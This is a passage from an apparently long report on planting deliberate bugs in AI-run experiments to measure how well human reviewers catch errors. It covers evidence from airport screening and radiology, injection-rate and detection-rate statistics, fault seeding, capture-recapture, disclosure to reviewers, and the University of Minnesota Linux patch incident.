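Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% when the same threats were spread over 1,000 bags.

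Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms in the laboratory, half of them showing cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal screening work, spread over many months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than double their miss rate in the laboratory. The laboratory session was obviously a test, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Wolfe suggests that low prevalence could account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses.

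This hospital study was effectively a drill, and it shows that a drill can measure detection without making flaws noticeably more common. Screening also resembles experiment review more than radar monitoring does, because radiologists can keep looking at the image until they decide. But a tumour is visible in the image, while a reviewer can notice an omitted control only by thinking of what should be there. None of these studies shows whether rarity makes people miss omissions as much as it makes them miss visible targets.

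Adding more reviewers does not always reduce the share of rare errors that are missed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. The rarity of cancerous cells had biased all of the students towards answering "healthy", so their errors did not cancel out.

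### When extra targets help

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people miss fewer rare targets, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists. The methods included making people respond more slowly, having them search in pairs, and adding common targets in the hope that people would also find more of the rare ones. The only method that worked inserted bursts of trials with many targets and full feedback between blocks with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms. Because they combined practice, feedback and high prevalence, the result does not show how much each contributed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), looks at feedback specifically.

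The failure of the common targets suggests that a drill full of data leaks would not make reviewers better at noticing omitted controls. Later experiments in which people searched for letters support this, since known targets with feedback reduced misses mainly for the letter that appeared most often among them. Decoys seem to help only when they are of the same kind as the target.

How often each kind of target appears may matter more than how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items, which could explain some of the misses.

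If a team plants the nine kinds of bug from the previous section equally often at an injection rate of 5%, each kind appears in about 0.6% of experiments, or fewer than three times a year per reviewer. Concentrating on two or three kinds, ideally ones that AI checkers tend to miss, would give reviewers more practice with each.

### The experiment on labelling rare events

Epping and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing an injection rate. Their 290 participants used DiagnosUs, an online platform where people label medical images and compete for small prizes. The task was again to recognise cancerous white blood cells. For one-third of the images, participants were told the correct answer after responding. They received no feedback on the other two-thirds, and the share of those images showing cancerous cells was always 20%.

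The researchers set the share of cancerous cells among the known images at 20% for some groups and 50% for others. At 20%, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. At 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The known images had changed how people judged the images without feedback, even though cancer was no more common among those.

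The change was large, considering that showing cancerous cells in half of the known images raised the overall prevalence only from 20% to 30%. However, only the known images counted towards the prizes, so participants had a reason to adopt whatever criterion suited those images. A laboratory that judges its reviewers by their scores on planted bugs would create the same incentive. The proportion of known cases, one in three, was also far higher than in any practical drill, because building that many experiments with known answers would take an enormous amount of work.

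### From the injection rate to the prevalence

Let p be the residual error rate and i the injection rate. If the team chooses experiments for planting at random, an experiment is sound only if it has neither a real error (probability 1 − p) nor a planted bug (probability 1 − i). The prevalence that the reviewer meets, P, is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − i)

When i is 5%, this gives 24% for a p of 20% (1 − 0.80 × 0.95), as in the running example, and about 6% for a p of 1%.

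The prevalence determines how much evidence an ideal reviewer would want before objecting. Suppose that what the reviewer sees is L times as likely if the experiment is flawed as if it is sound. The odds that the experiment is flawed are then L × P ÷ (1 − P). Objecting is the better choice if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, are greater than the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the ideal criterion:

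L > ((1 − P) ÷ P) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

This is a shorter form of the threshold from the first section. Each cost is now how much worse a mistake is than the right decision, so the values of hits and correct rejections no longer appear separately. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold equals the odds that an experiment is sound. The table shows how planting bugs in 5% of experiments changes the threshold.

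| | p = 20% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, without and with the drill | 20% → 24% | 1% → 6% |
| Odds that an experiment is sound | 4 → 3.2 | 99 → 15.8 |
| Real errors found by an ideal reviewer (d′ = 1.8) | 55% → 60% | 5% → 26% |
| Real errors found by people, rough estimate | 74% → 75% | 56% → 66% |

The last row is there because people respond to rarity much less strongly than the formula implies they should. In the luggage experiment, people found 80% of the threats when half of the bags contained one. When only 2% of bags did, they found 60%, whereas an ideal observer with the same skill who weighed misses and false alarms equally would have found only about 7%. The estimates for people assume that reviewers' detection follows the trend between the 80% and 60% results, on the scale that d′ uses. That is a big assumption for a different task, and the estimate at 1% is slightly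 outside the experiment's range.

If the estimates are about right, the 150 planted bugs would lead reviewers to find about three more real errors a year when p is 1%, and about seven more when it is 20%. The share of real errors found rises much more at 1%, but there are only 30 to find. Neither gain is large for that much planting, so a drill would have to be worth running mainly for what it measures, unless a single missed error is very expensive.

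### What planting does to the costs

The formula treats planted bugs and real errors alike, but missing a real error is worse, because the release gate should stop a planted bug from doing any harm. If a reviewer cared only about real errors and considered a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best threshold would still be 99 when p is 1%, however many bugs the team planted. The drill lowers the threshold to 15.8, so reviewers object on weaker evidence. This has the same effect as telling an ideal reviewer that a miss is 6.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

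For the ideal reviewer in the table, when p is 1%, the drill adds about 20 false alarms a year and finds about six more real errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the laboratory. It is if a missed error could spoil an expensive training run and a false alarm takes an hour of someone's time, but less so if every objection delays a project by a week and later experiments would expose most errors anyway.

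The same reasoning gives the injection rate that would make an ideal reviewer behave as if a miss cost k times as much as a false alarm:

i = p(k − 1) ÷ (1 + p(k − 1))

For k = 10, the required planting rate is about 8% when p is 1%, but 64% when p is 20%. Planting is therefore an impractical way to make reviewers less strict where real errors are common. Explaining the consequences of wrong decisions to them, or changing what an approval requires, would take far less effort.

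The calculation also applies to each kind of bug separately. Suppose omitted controls are half of the real errors that get past the AI checkers, so that 0.5% of experiments have one. The odds against an omitted control are then 199 to 1. At an injection rate of 5%, the odds fall to about 17 to 1 if all the planted bugs are omitted controls, but only to about 99 to 1 if one in ten is. A reviewer in the second drill would have much less reason to look for omitted controls.

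### When a flaw is probably a test

A high injection rate can also make reviewers take flaws less seriously. In the running example with AI checkers, reviewers find 21 real errors and 105 planted bugs a year, so five in six of these finds are planted. A reviewer who finds unequal training steps would be right to suspect a test. They might then report the flaw in a single line without asking whether the same script has affected other experiments, or give in easily when a colleague defends the result.

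None of the prevalence experiments measured this effect, because their participants had no reason to treat planted and real targets differently. If reviewers find both kinds equally often, the planted share of finds is i ÷ (i + p), which stays below half only while the injection rate i is lower than the residual error rate p. The risk is much smaller when p is 20%, since only 105 of 525 true finds are then planted. When p is 1%, the injection rates that bring the odds down most also produce the highest share of planted finds, as the next table shows.

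| Injection rate | Planted bugs per reviewer per year | Odds that an experiment is sound | Share of finds that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 99 | 0% |
| 1% | 5 | 49 | 50% |
| 4% | 20 | 19 | 80% |
| 5% | 25 | 16 | 83% |
| 19% | 95 | 4 | 95% |

The team would have to plant bugs in 19% of experiments to make flaws as common as they were before it had AI checkers. Nineteen out of every twenty flaws reviewers found would then be planted ones.

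Airports typically project threats into about 1% to 4% of bags, so an injection rate of 5% is slightly above their range. But the airport rates would give experiment reviewers far less practice than screeners get, because reviewers check far fewer items. A screener who looks at 1,000 bags in a day would see 10 to 40 planted threats that day. At the same rates, a reviewer who checks ten experiments a week would see about 5 to 20 planted bugs in a year.

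Airports also accept that almost every bomb a screener finds is planted. This wastes little time because the software can immediately show that the threat was artificial. A reviewer, however, may spend an afternoon working out how a bug affected the results before learning that it was planted. A laboratory should therefore be more reluctant than an airport to let planted bugs outnumber real ones.

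### When to plant the bugs

The simplest schedule gives every experiment the same chance of carrying a planted bug, and the team should let a random number generator choose which ones do. If the team instead plants exactly one bug per reviewer every two weeks, a reviewer who has found it knows that any errors in that period's remaining experiments are real. When p, the share of experiments with a real error, is 1%, the odds are then 99 to 1 against an error in each remaining experiment, and the reviewer may relax.

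With random planting at 5%, finding a planted bug doesn't help a reviewer predict whether the next experiment has one. The timing will look uneven. A reviewer has a 13% chance of getting no planted bugs in a given four-week period, and a 9% chance of getting two or more in a given week. The team should not even this out, because that would make the timing predictable again. Reviewers may still feel that they have "had theirs" after finding one, so it helps to tell them that the chance for the next experiment is still 5%.

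There is little reason to expect steady bug planting to improve error detection more than a second reviewer would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (known cases) among ordinary scans did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

An adaptive schedule adjusts the injection rate, i, as the rate of real errors, p, changes. To keep the prevalence at a chosen level T, the team would set i to 1 − (1 − T) ÷ (1 − p). For a prevalence of 10%, it would plant bugs in about 5% of experiments when p is 5%, and in about 9% when p falls to 1%. But p is hardest to estimate when it is low. If an audit of 100 experiments finds one flaw, the confidence interval for p corresponds to injection rates from about 5% to 10%.

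A team could instead plant more bugs for reviewers who have missed some recently. That would give practice to those who seem to need it, but it would distort their scores. A reviewer who sees more flaws is likely to object more readily, so their detection rate may rise while their sensitivity stays the same. With only 25 planted bugs a year for each reviewer, some would also get extra bugs because of misses that were just bad luck. A laboratory that wants to compare reviewers or years should keep the injection rate fixed for the whole period.

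Bursts have the best experimental support as a way to sustain detection. Wolfe reports that a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help people in a later block with few targets and no feedback. He also mentions some evidence that the method is useful in airports, but his group had not been able to try it in radiology. These studies do not show whether the benefit would last through months of ordinary reviewing.

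In an AI laboratory, each reviewer could check a burst of ten past experiments every three months, five of them with planted bugs, and get the answers immediately. This would add 40 reviews a year to a reviewer's usual 500 and provide practice on 20 planted bugs. The bugs never enter live work, so they don't make reviewers suspect that a flaw in a live experiment is a test. But reviewers know that a burst is an exercise and will soon guess that half of the experiments are flawed, so their scores would overstate how well they do in ordinary reviews.

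A laboratory with a residual error rate near 20% would do little to keep reviewers alert by using either method, so it should plant only as many bugs as it needs for measurement. A laboratory with a rate near 1% could use bursts for practice and plant bugs in perhaps 2% of live experiments to measure detection. In the running example, that means planting 60 bugs a year in live work instead of 150. Planted bugs would still make up two-thirds of the flaws that reviewers find in live work, down from five-sixths with 150.

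## Measuring detection and estimating missed errors

Planting fewer bugs makes the detection rate less certain. A team needs to know how uncertain that rate is before using it to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss.

### The detection rate and its interval

If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted bugs, their detection rate is 70%. With another 20 bugs of the same kind, they might have found 12 or 16. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result: if a team calculated one every year, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate. With p for the detection rate, n for the number of planted bugs and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

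(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| | Found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of nine kinds of bug, one year | 12 of 17 | 71% | 46.9% to 86.7% |
| A short trial | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48.1% to 85.5% |
| One reviewer, one year | 18 of 25 | 72% | 52.4% to 85.7% |
| The team, planting in 2% of experiments | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57.5% to 80.1% |
| The team, planting in 5% of experiments | 105 of 150 | 70% | 62.2% to 76.8% |

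Textbooks often give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly for samples this small. If reviewers find all 20 bugs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* in which the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 results. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using the bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the data, for samples under 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results.

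Comparing detection rates between two years takes more data than measuring the rate in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 80%, a team needs about 290 planted bugs in each period, which means running the drill for nearly two years both before and after the change. A drill of this size can show that reviewers miss about a third of the bugs, but usually not whether a new checklist has made them slightly better at finding them.

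### When many results come from few experiments

These intervals assume that the results are independent. They aren't if, for example, the builder sends the same altered experiment to all six reviewers. The reviewers then tend to all catch the bug or all miss it, depending on how obvious it is, so their six results contain much less information than results from six different bugs would.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a small study of AI code review, shows how much this can matter. Kwon planted defects in eight files and ran several review methods three times on each file, for a total of 24 runs per method. A method that gave the AI reviewers a second pass over the code found the defect in 22 runs, and a single-pass method found it in 14. If each method's 24 runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017), which most journals would accept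 as significant.

But the runs were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and method, all three runs gave the same result. When results are counted by file, the two-pass method did better on five files and tied on three. If the methods were equally good, one of them would do better on all five untied files one time in 16, so the corrected p is 0.0625. The correction raised the p for a second comparison, with an outside tool, from 0.019 to 0.109. Neither result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Kwon calculates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more runs on the same eight would not help.

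Drill designers can estimate the loss of precision in advance. If m reviewers check each altered experiment and their results have correlation ρ, then n results are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose the 150 results come from all six reviewers checking the same 25 altered experiments, with a correlation of 0.4. They are then equivalent to about 150 ÷ 3 = 50 independent results, and the interval widens from 62–77% to about 56–81%.

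Published studies of planted errors correct for this in the analysis. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) groups its results by error, giving 145 groups. Such corrections need a fair number of groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction still gives misleading intervals when data are scarce. It is safer to put each planted bug in a different experiment and send that experiment to one reviewer, as the running example does.

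### Why a drill needs sound experiments too

A detection rate should be reported with a false alarm rate, and Mahmud's test of AI models as reviewers of hardware designs is an extreme example of why. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the flawed designs, slightly fewer than the 2.6% missed by Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. Sensitivity (d′), which takes both rates into account, works out to about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 4.0 for Haiku, so choosing by detection rate alone would have meant picking the worse reviewer.

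People also vary in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that some airport screeners almost never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted threat, while one did so on 19% of them. A drill can also shift a team's criterion without improving its ability to tell bugs from correct work. For example, if the detection rate rises from 70% to 80% while the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 17%, d′, which measures that ability, stays at about 1.8.

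Counting objections to experiments without a planted bug doesn't give the false alarm rate, because some of those experiments (20% in the running example) contain real errors. Airports have the same difficulty when screeners stop a bag that has no planted threat, since it may hold a real weapon or an oversized bottle of shampoo. Hofer and Schwaninger could measure false alarms properly only for checked luggage, where the software shows complete images of bags, half of which were known to be harmless.

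The clean control is a laboratory's equivalent. It is an experiment that experts have already examined closely and found sound. The audit described in the previous section supplies some of these controls. If two experts examine 100 experiments and find 80 of them sound, the team can send those 80 through the ordinary review queue. If reviewers object to eight of the 80, their false alarm rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 19%.

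An objection to a clean control is worth checking before it is counted as a false alarm. Zubeldia and colleagues gave their AI reviewers an unaltered copy of every paper, but had each complaint about it checked before calling it false, because a published paper can contain errors of its own. In Mahmud's test, all 12 models objected to only one of the designs labeled correct, and they had noticed a mismatch between the design and its written specification that the people who built the test had missed.

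Clean controls also show how many hits are luck, because a reviewer who objects often will sometimes object to an experiment that happens to contain a planted bug. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in Mahmud's test, marked 74% of the flawed designs as flawed but correctly explained the flaw in only 41%.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Harlan Mills's fault seeding adapts a method that biologists use to count fish and other wild animals. In a drill, it rests on the assumption that reviewers find the same share of planted bugs as of real errors:

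planted bugs found ÷ planted bugs = real errors found ÷ real errors present

The team knows every number here except the last. Rearranging gives:

real errors present = real errors found ÷ detection rate on planted bugs

In the running example, reviewers find 105 of 150 planted bugs (70%) and 420 real errors. The estimated total is 420 ÷ 0.70 = 600 real errors, of which reviewers missed 180. The interval for the detection rate, 62.2% to 76.8%, gives a range of about 547 to 675 real errors, or 127 to 255 missed. Chance also affects how many real errors reviewers find, which widens the range a little more.

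Only confirmed errors may go into the formula. Reviewers with a false alarm rate of 10% would object to about 228 of the 2,280 sound experiments in a year. If the team added those to the 420 real errors found, it would estimate 648 ÷ 0.70 = 926 errors instead of 600. Ecologists have the same problem when a misread genetic sample adds a "ghost" animal to the count. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simple case the overestimate depends only on precision, the share of finds that are genuine. Here the precision is 420 ÷ 648, or 65%, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.54.

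The method works much less well when real errors are rare. With AI checkers, finding 21 real errors gives an estimate of 30 present and 9 missed, which happens to be correct. But reviewers who find 70% of errors on average will find anything from 16 to 26 out of 30 in a given year. If they find 16, they have missed 14, but the formula gives only 7 missed. If they find 26, they have missed 4, but the formula gives 11. The estimate is reasonable as a long-run average, but from year to year it moves in the opposite direction to the number of errors actually missed.

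### When planted bugs are easier to find

The weakest part of fault seeding is the assumption that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. In every row of the table below, reviewers find 420 of 600 real errors and miss 180. Only the detection rate on planted bugs changes.

| Detection rate on planted bugs | Estimated real errors | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 700 | 280 |
| 70% | 600 | 180 |
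| 80% | 525 | 105 |
| 90% | 467 | 47 |

If reviewers' detection rate is ten percentage points higher for planted bugs than for real errors, the team's estimate leaves out 75 of the 180 missed errors. If it is twenty points higher, the estimate leaves out about three-quarters of them. Planted bugs are more likely to be easier to find than real errors than harder. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites the view of software reliability specialists that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Mills's formula, applied to Mahmud's real and artificial bugs, would have estimated about 9 missed real bugs instead of 28.

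The mix of bugs can cause the same problem even when every planted bug is realistic. Suppose half of the 600 real errors are visible in the code and reviewers find 90% of them, while the other half are omissions and reviewers find 50%. Reviewers then find 270 + 150 = 420 real errors and miss 180. If the builder plants 120 code bugs and only 30 omissions because code bugs are easier to make, reviewers find 108 + 15 = 123 of the 150 planted bugs, or 82%. The formula then gives 512 real errors and 92 missed, about half the true 180.

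The remedy is to estimate each kind of bug separately and add the results: 270 ÷ 0.9 + 150 ÷ 0.5 = 600. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, works out this approach for errors that fall into known classes of difficulty. But the approach needs enough planted bugs of every kind. If reviewers find 15 of 30 planted omissions, the interval for their detection rate is 33% to 67%, so the number of real omissions, estimated at 300, could be from 224 to 452.

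Any such estimate leaves out some errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), seven of 100 errors planted in scientific papers were missed by every AI system tested. A drill deliberately excludes bugs that no reviewer could detect from the package, so fault seeding can't estimate how many real errors leave no evidence there.

The expert audit provides a partial check on whether reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. If the experts find 20 real errors in 100 experiments and the reviewers, working separately, have found 14 of them, the reviewers' detection rate on real errors is 70%. But with only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 48.1%, so the audit would reveal a 30-point gap between the detection rates for planted and real errors, but probably not a 10-point one.

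### Two independent reviewers

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed errors without planting any. Two reviewers check the same experiments separately, and the team counts how many errors both of them found. If the second reviewer found 70% of the errors on the first reviewer's list, they probably found about 70% of all the errors. This leads to:

real errors present = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both

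Suppose two reviewers check 500 experiments that contain 100 real errors. Each finds 70, and 49 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 70 × 70 ÷ 49 = 100. Together they find 91 different errors and miss nine.

This method uses real errors, so no one has to build realistic bugs. But the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose each reviewer finds 90% of 50 easy errors and 50% of 50 hard ones. Each still finds 70, but they now have about 53 in common, because both tend to find the easy ones. The estimated total falls to about 92. Together the reviewers have missed 13 errors, but the formula estimates that they missed between five and six.

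The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reads only code and the other checks only statistics, their lists hardly overlap, which inflates the estimate. When the counts are small, a single shared find can change the estimate a lot. In the Air Force report's example, one debugger finds 20 errors and another finds 25, and the estimate is 125, 100 or 83 depending on whether they share four, five or six. If they share none, the formula gives no estimate. A common correction, due to Chapman, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, so it always gives a number.

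Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method with professional inspectors at NASA, using software requirements documents whose defects were already known. With two or three inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. With four or five, the best versions typically came within 5% to 16% of the true number of defects. A laboratory is unlikely to have four people review every experiment, so it should treat an estimate from two reviewers as a minimum.

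*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (McConnell, 1997) advises software teams to estimate defects with several methods and compare the answers. In an invented example, fault seeding gives an estimate of 967 defects, and capture-recapture, which compares two separate pools of bug reports, gives 933. Estimates that agree can still both be too low, because both methods tend to undercount hard errors. This happens if, for example, two reviewers never think to ask about a missing control and the builder plants mostly data leaks. A large disagreement is more informative. If capture-recapture gives many more missed errors than fault seeding does, the planted bugs are probably too easy.

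### What airport data show about individual scores

Airports have far more data on planted threats than any laboratory will have on planted bugs. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses four years of records from a European airport's cabin baggage checkpoints, where software projected threat images into 2.9% of bags. The records cover 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners.

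Buser and colleagues wanted to know whether a screener's hit rate was reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them rather than luck, so it ranges from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). To measure it, they randomly split each screener's planted images into two halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. They repeated this 10,000 times.

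About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Test designers usually regard 0.7 as the minimum for a first impression or for comparing groups. For scores with consequences for a person, they want at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9. The number of images needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Screeners had become better at detection or more familiar with the images, which raised hit rates and made their scores harder to tell apart.

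Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past 474 of the screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which corresponds to a rise from 79% to about 85%. So the scores predicted how well people found real objects, although each screener's score was based on more than 1,000 planted images on average.

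However, screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. The scores can therefore show who is better at the job while overstating how many real threats people catch. A laboratory's planted bugs could likewise rank its reviewers correctly but make Mills's estimate of missed errors much too low. The airport's data also contain no usable false alarm rate, so some of the higher scores may belong to screeners who stop more bags.

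### Scoring teams and scoring reviewers

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test, and it closely matched the airport data. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 100 planted bugs give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.9 requires k = (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1) = 3.86 times as many, or about 386, while a reviewer in the running example gets 25 a year.

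| Reliability | Planted bugs per reviewer | Years at 25 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 171 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 386 | 15 |

On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the variation in one year's individual scores would be due to luck. Even if all six reviewers had the same true detection rate of 70%, the highest scorer would typically find about six more of their 25 bugs than the lowest, a gap of more than 20 percentage points. A manager who saw that gap would probably believe that the highest scorer was a much better reviewer than the lowest.

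The airport figure may not transfer to a laboratory, because reliability depends on how much the people being measured differ. Hofer and Schwaninger found reliabilities of at most 0.58 for cabin baggage even with seven months of data, but above 0.9 for checked luggage with six months or more. The checked-luggage images were harder, and the screeners' scores on them varied more.

Reviewers of AI-run experiments may differ even more, since some open the code and others read only the write-up. With an average detection rate of 70%, a reliability of 0.7 from 100 bugs implies that reviewers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the standard deviation were 15 points, about 20 bugs would be enough for a reliability of 0.7 and about 75 for 0.9, and a year's scores would begin to distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones. But a team of six can't tell how widely its reviewers'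 true rates vary, because six people are too few to estimate the spread.

A laboratory can therefore report a yearly detection rate for the team, with its interval, and use it to decide whether reviews need more time or a second reader. An individual's yearly score can reveal only a very large problem. If a reviewer finds 8 of 25 bugs, the interval is about 17% to 52%, well below the team's 70%, and the laboratory should find out why. If one reviewer finds 15 and another finds 20, the difference is too small to justify treating them differently.

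If a team wants to compare reviewers, it should give them all the same altered experiments, so that no one gets a harder set by chance. But that brings back the clustering problem, which makes the team's detection rate less certain. For most laboratories the team's rate is more useful, so giving each reviewer separate bugs is the better choice.

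## What reviewers are told and what they agree to

A detection rate also depends on what reviewers knew about the drill. Someone who expects a planted bug will probably read the logs more closely than someone who has never heard of the drill. What a laboratory tells its reviewers affects whether they still trust it after it first reveals a planted bug.

### Five levels of disclosure

The table compares five levels of disclosure, from complete secrecy to a label on each altered package. No experiment appears to have compared all five, so the entries are reasoned guesses.

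| What reviewers know | What the detection rate measures | Vigilance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary reviewing, until someone finds out | No gain from expecting a test | Severe damage on discovery |
| That a drill exists | Reviewing under a drill | Probably some gain | Little damage if the terms are fair |
| Its rate and kinds of bug | The same, but too high for the listed kinds | More for listed kinds, perhaps less for others | Slightly better still |
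| That a session is about to start | What reviewers can do when they try | A gain that may end with the session | Little risk |
| Which packages are altered | Whether reviewers can locate a flaw they know is there | Practice only | Almost no risk |

A drill can't stay secret for long, although secrecy seems ideal for measurement because reviewers don't change their habits. In the running example, the six reviewers together find about two planted bugs a week. Whoever finds one will want to know how the error arose and whether other experiments have it too. The colleague who runs the drill must then either reveal the secret or lie.

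Once reviewers know about the drill, their detection rate measures how well they review while it is running, which is what the laboratory needs to know for as long as the drill continues. The expert audit can provide a detection rate for the period before the drill began.

Disclosing the injection rate to reviewers does little harm. If they aren't told, they will guess, and someone who guesses 30% may treat every oddity as a test. Telling them which kinds of bugs are planted is riskier, because reviewers who expect data leaks and unequal training will probably look for those first and give less thought to a missing control.

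Comparing announced sessions with ordinary work can help explain why reviewers miss bugs. If reviewers find 90% of planted bugs in an announced session but 70% of similar bugs in ordinary work, they have the skill and probably lack time or attention. If they find 70% in both, more vigilance is unlikely to help, and they may need training or better tools.

Marked packages suit new reviewers who are learning what a flaw looks like. They are also the safest, since anyone who opens one can see that the result is false. But if the laboratory marks every altered package, reviewers know that any error in an unmarked package is real, and the drill no longer makes flaws seem more common in live work.

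For most laboratories, the best choice is to announce the drill and its approximate rate but keep the timing and the mix of bugs secret.

### The flawed patches sent to Linux

The best-known case of secretly planting bugs involved the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers propose changes to the kernel, called patches, and maintainers decide which to accept. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to show that someone could hide a vulnerability in a small, useful-looking fix.

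The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) describes five patches that the researchers sent that August under two false names, one of them "James Bond". One was an honest fix sent under a false name by accident. Another was meant to be flawed but was correct because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked, and a maintainer accepted it. Maintainers accepted none of the other three, which were flawed.

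The study therefore contained only three working planted bugs, and it isn't clear whether reviewers found them. The board says the maintainers recognised all three patches as wrong. IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference that had accepted the resulting paper, found that the maintainers' reasons for rejecting the patches did not necessarily concern the planted bugs. Without a rule set beforehand for what counts as finding a bug, the results can be read either way.

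The researchers ran the experiment and submitted the paper before consulting their university's institutional review board, the body that reviews research on people. They consulted the board only after the paper's abstract drew complaints online in November 2020 and the conference asked them to. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. When the conference's programme committee looked again the following spring, it concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail about the experiment.

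A new batch of patches from the same group set off that second look in April 2021. The group had submitted them in good faith, but they were poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were another experiment, asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university, and began a review of everything it had contributed. He later told Times Higher Education that, as someone who had been "researched on", "I was not happy to have this pointed out to me after the fact" (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021). The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper within a week of the ban.

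Sharma reported in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that more than 80 developers helped with the review and repairs. Of 435 patches, they judged 349 correct and marked 39 for removal and replacement, including the correct patch sent under a false name. Other developers had already found and fixed mistakes in another 25. The rest were mostly obsolete or unrelated to the group.

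More than 60 of the university's patches, about one in seven, were therefore wrong when maintainers accepted them. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says its researchers sent all their earlier patches in good faith. If so, the audit of these honest patches revealed far more about what kernel review misses than the planted bugs did.

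### Separating consent from containment

The consent problems would have remained even if no flawed code could have reached a user. The maintainers did not know they were in a study. The researchers used false names to agree to a legal statement about the origin of their code, and nobody debriefed the maintainers afterwards. One maintainer spent time suggesting corrections to what looked like a beginner's patch. The sender already knew the patch was wrong and never replied. The Linux board called reviewers' time the scarcest resource.

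The containment problems would have remained even if every maintainer had agreed to the study, because Linux runs on other people's computers and a planted bug could have reached them. IEEE S&P listed this risk separately from the deception and the missing debriefing. The one patch that entered the kernel repository did no harm, but only because it happened to be correct. It was still there eight months later, when Kroah-Hartman asked for its removal.

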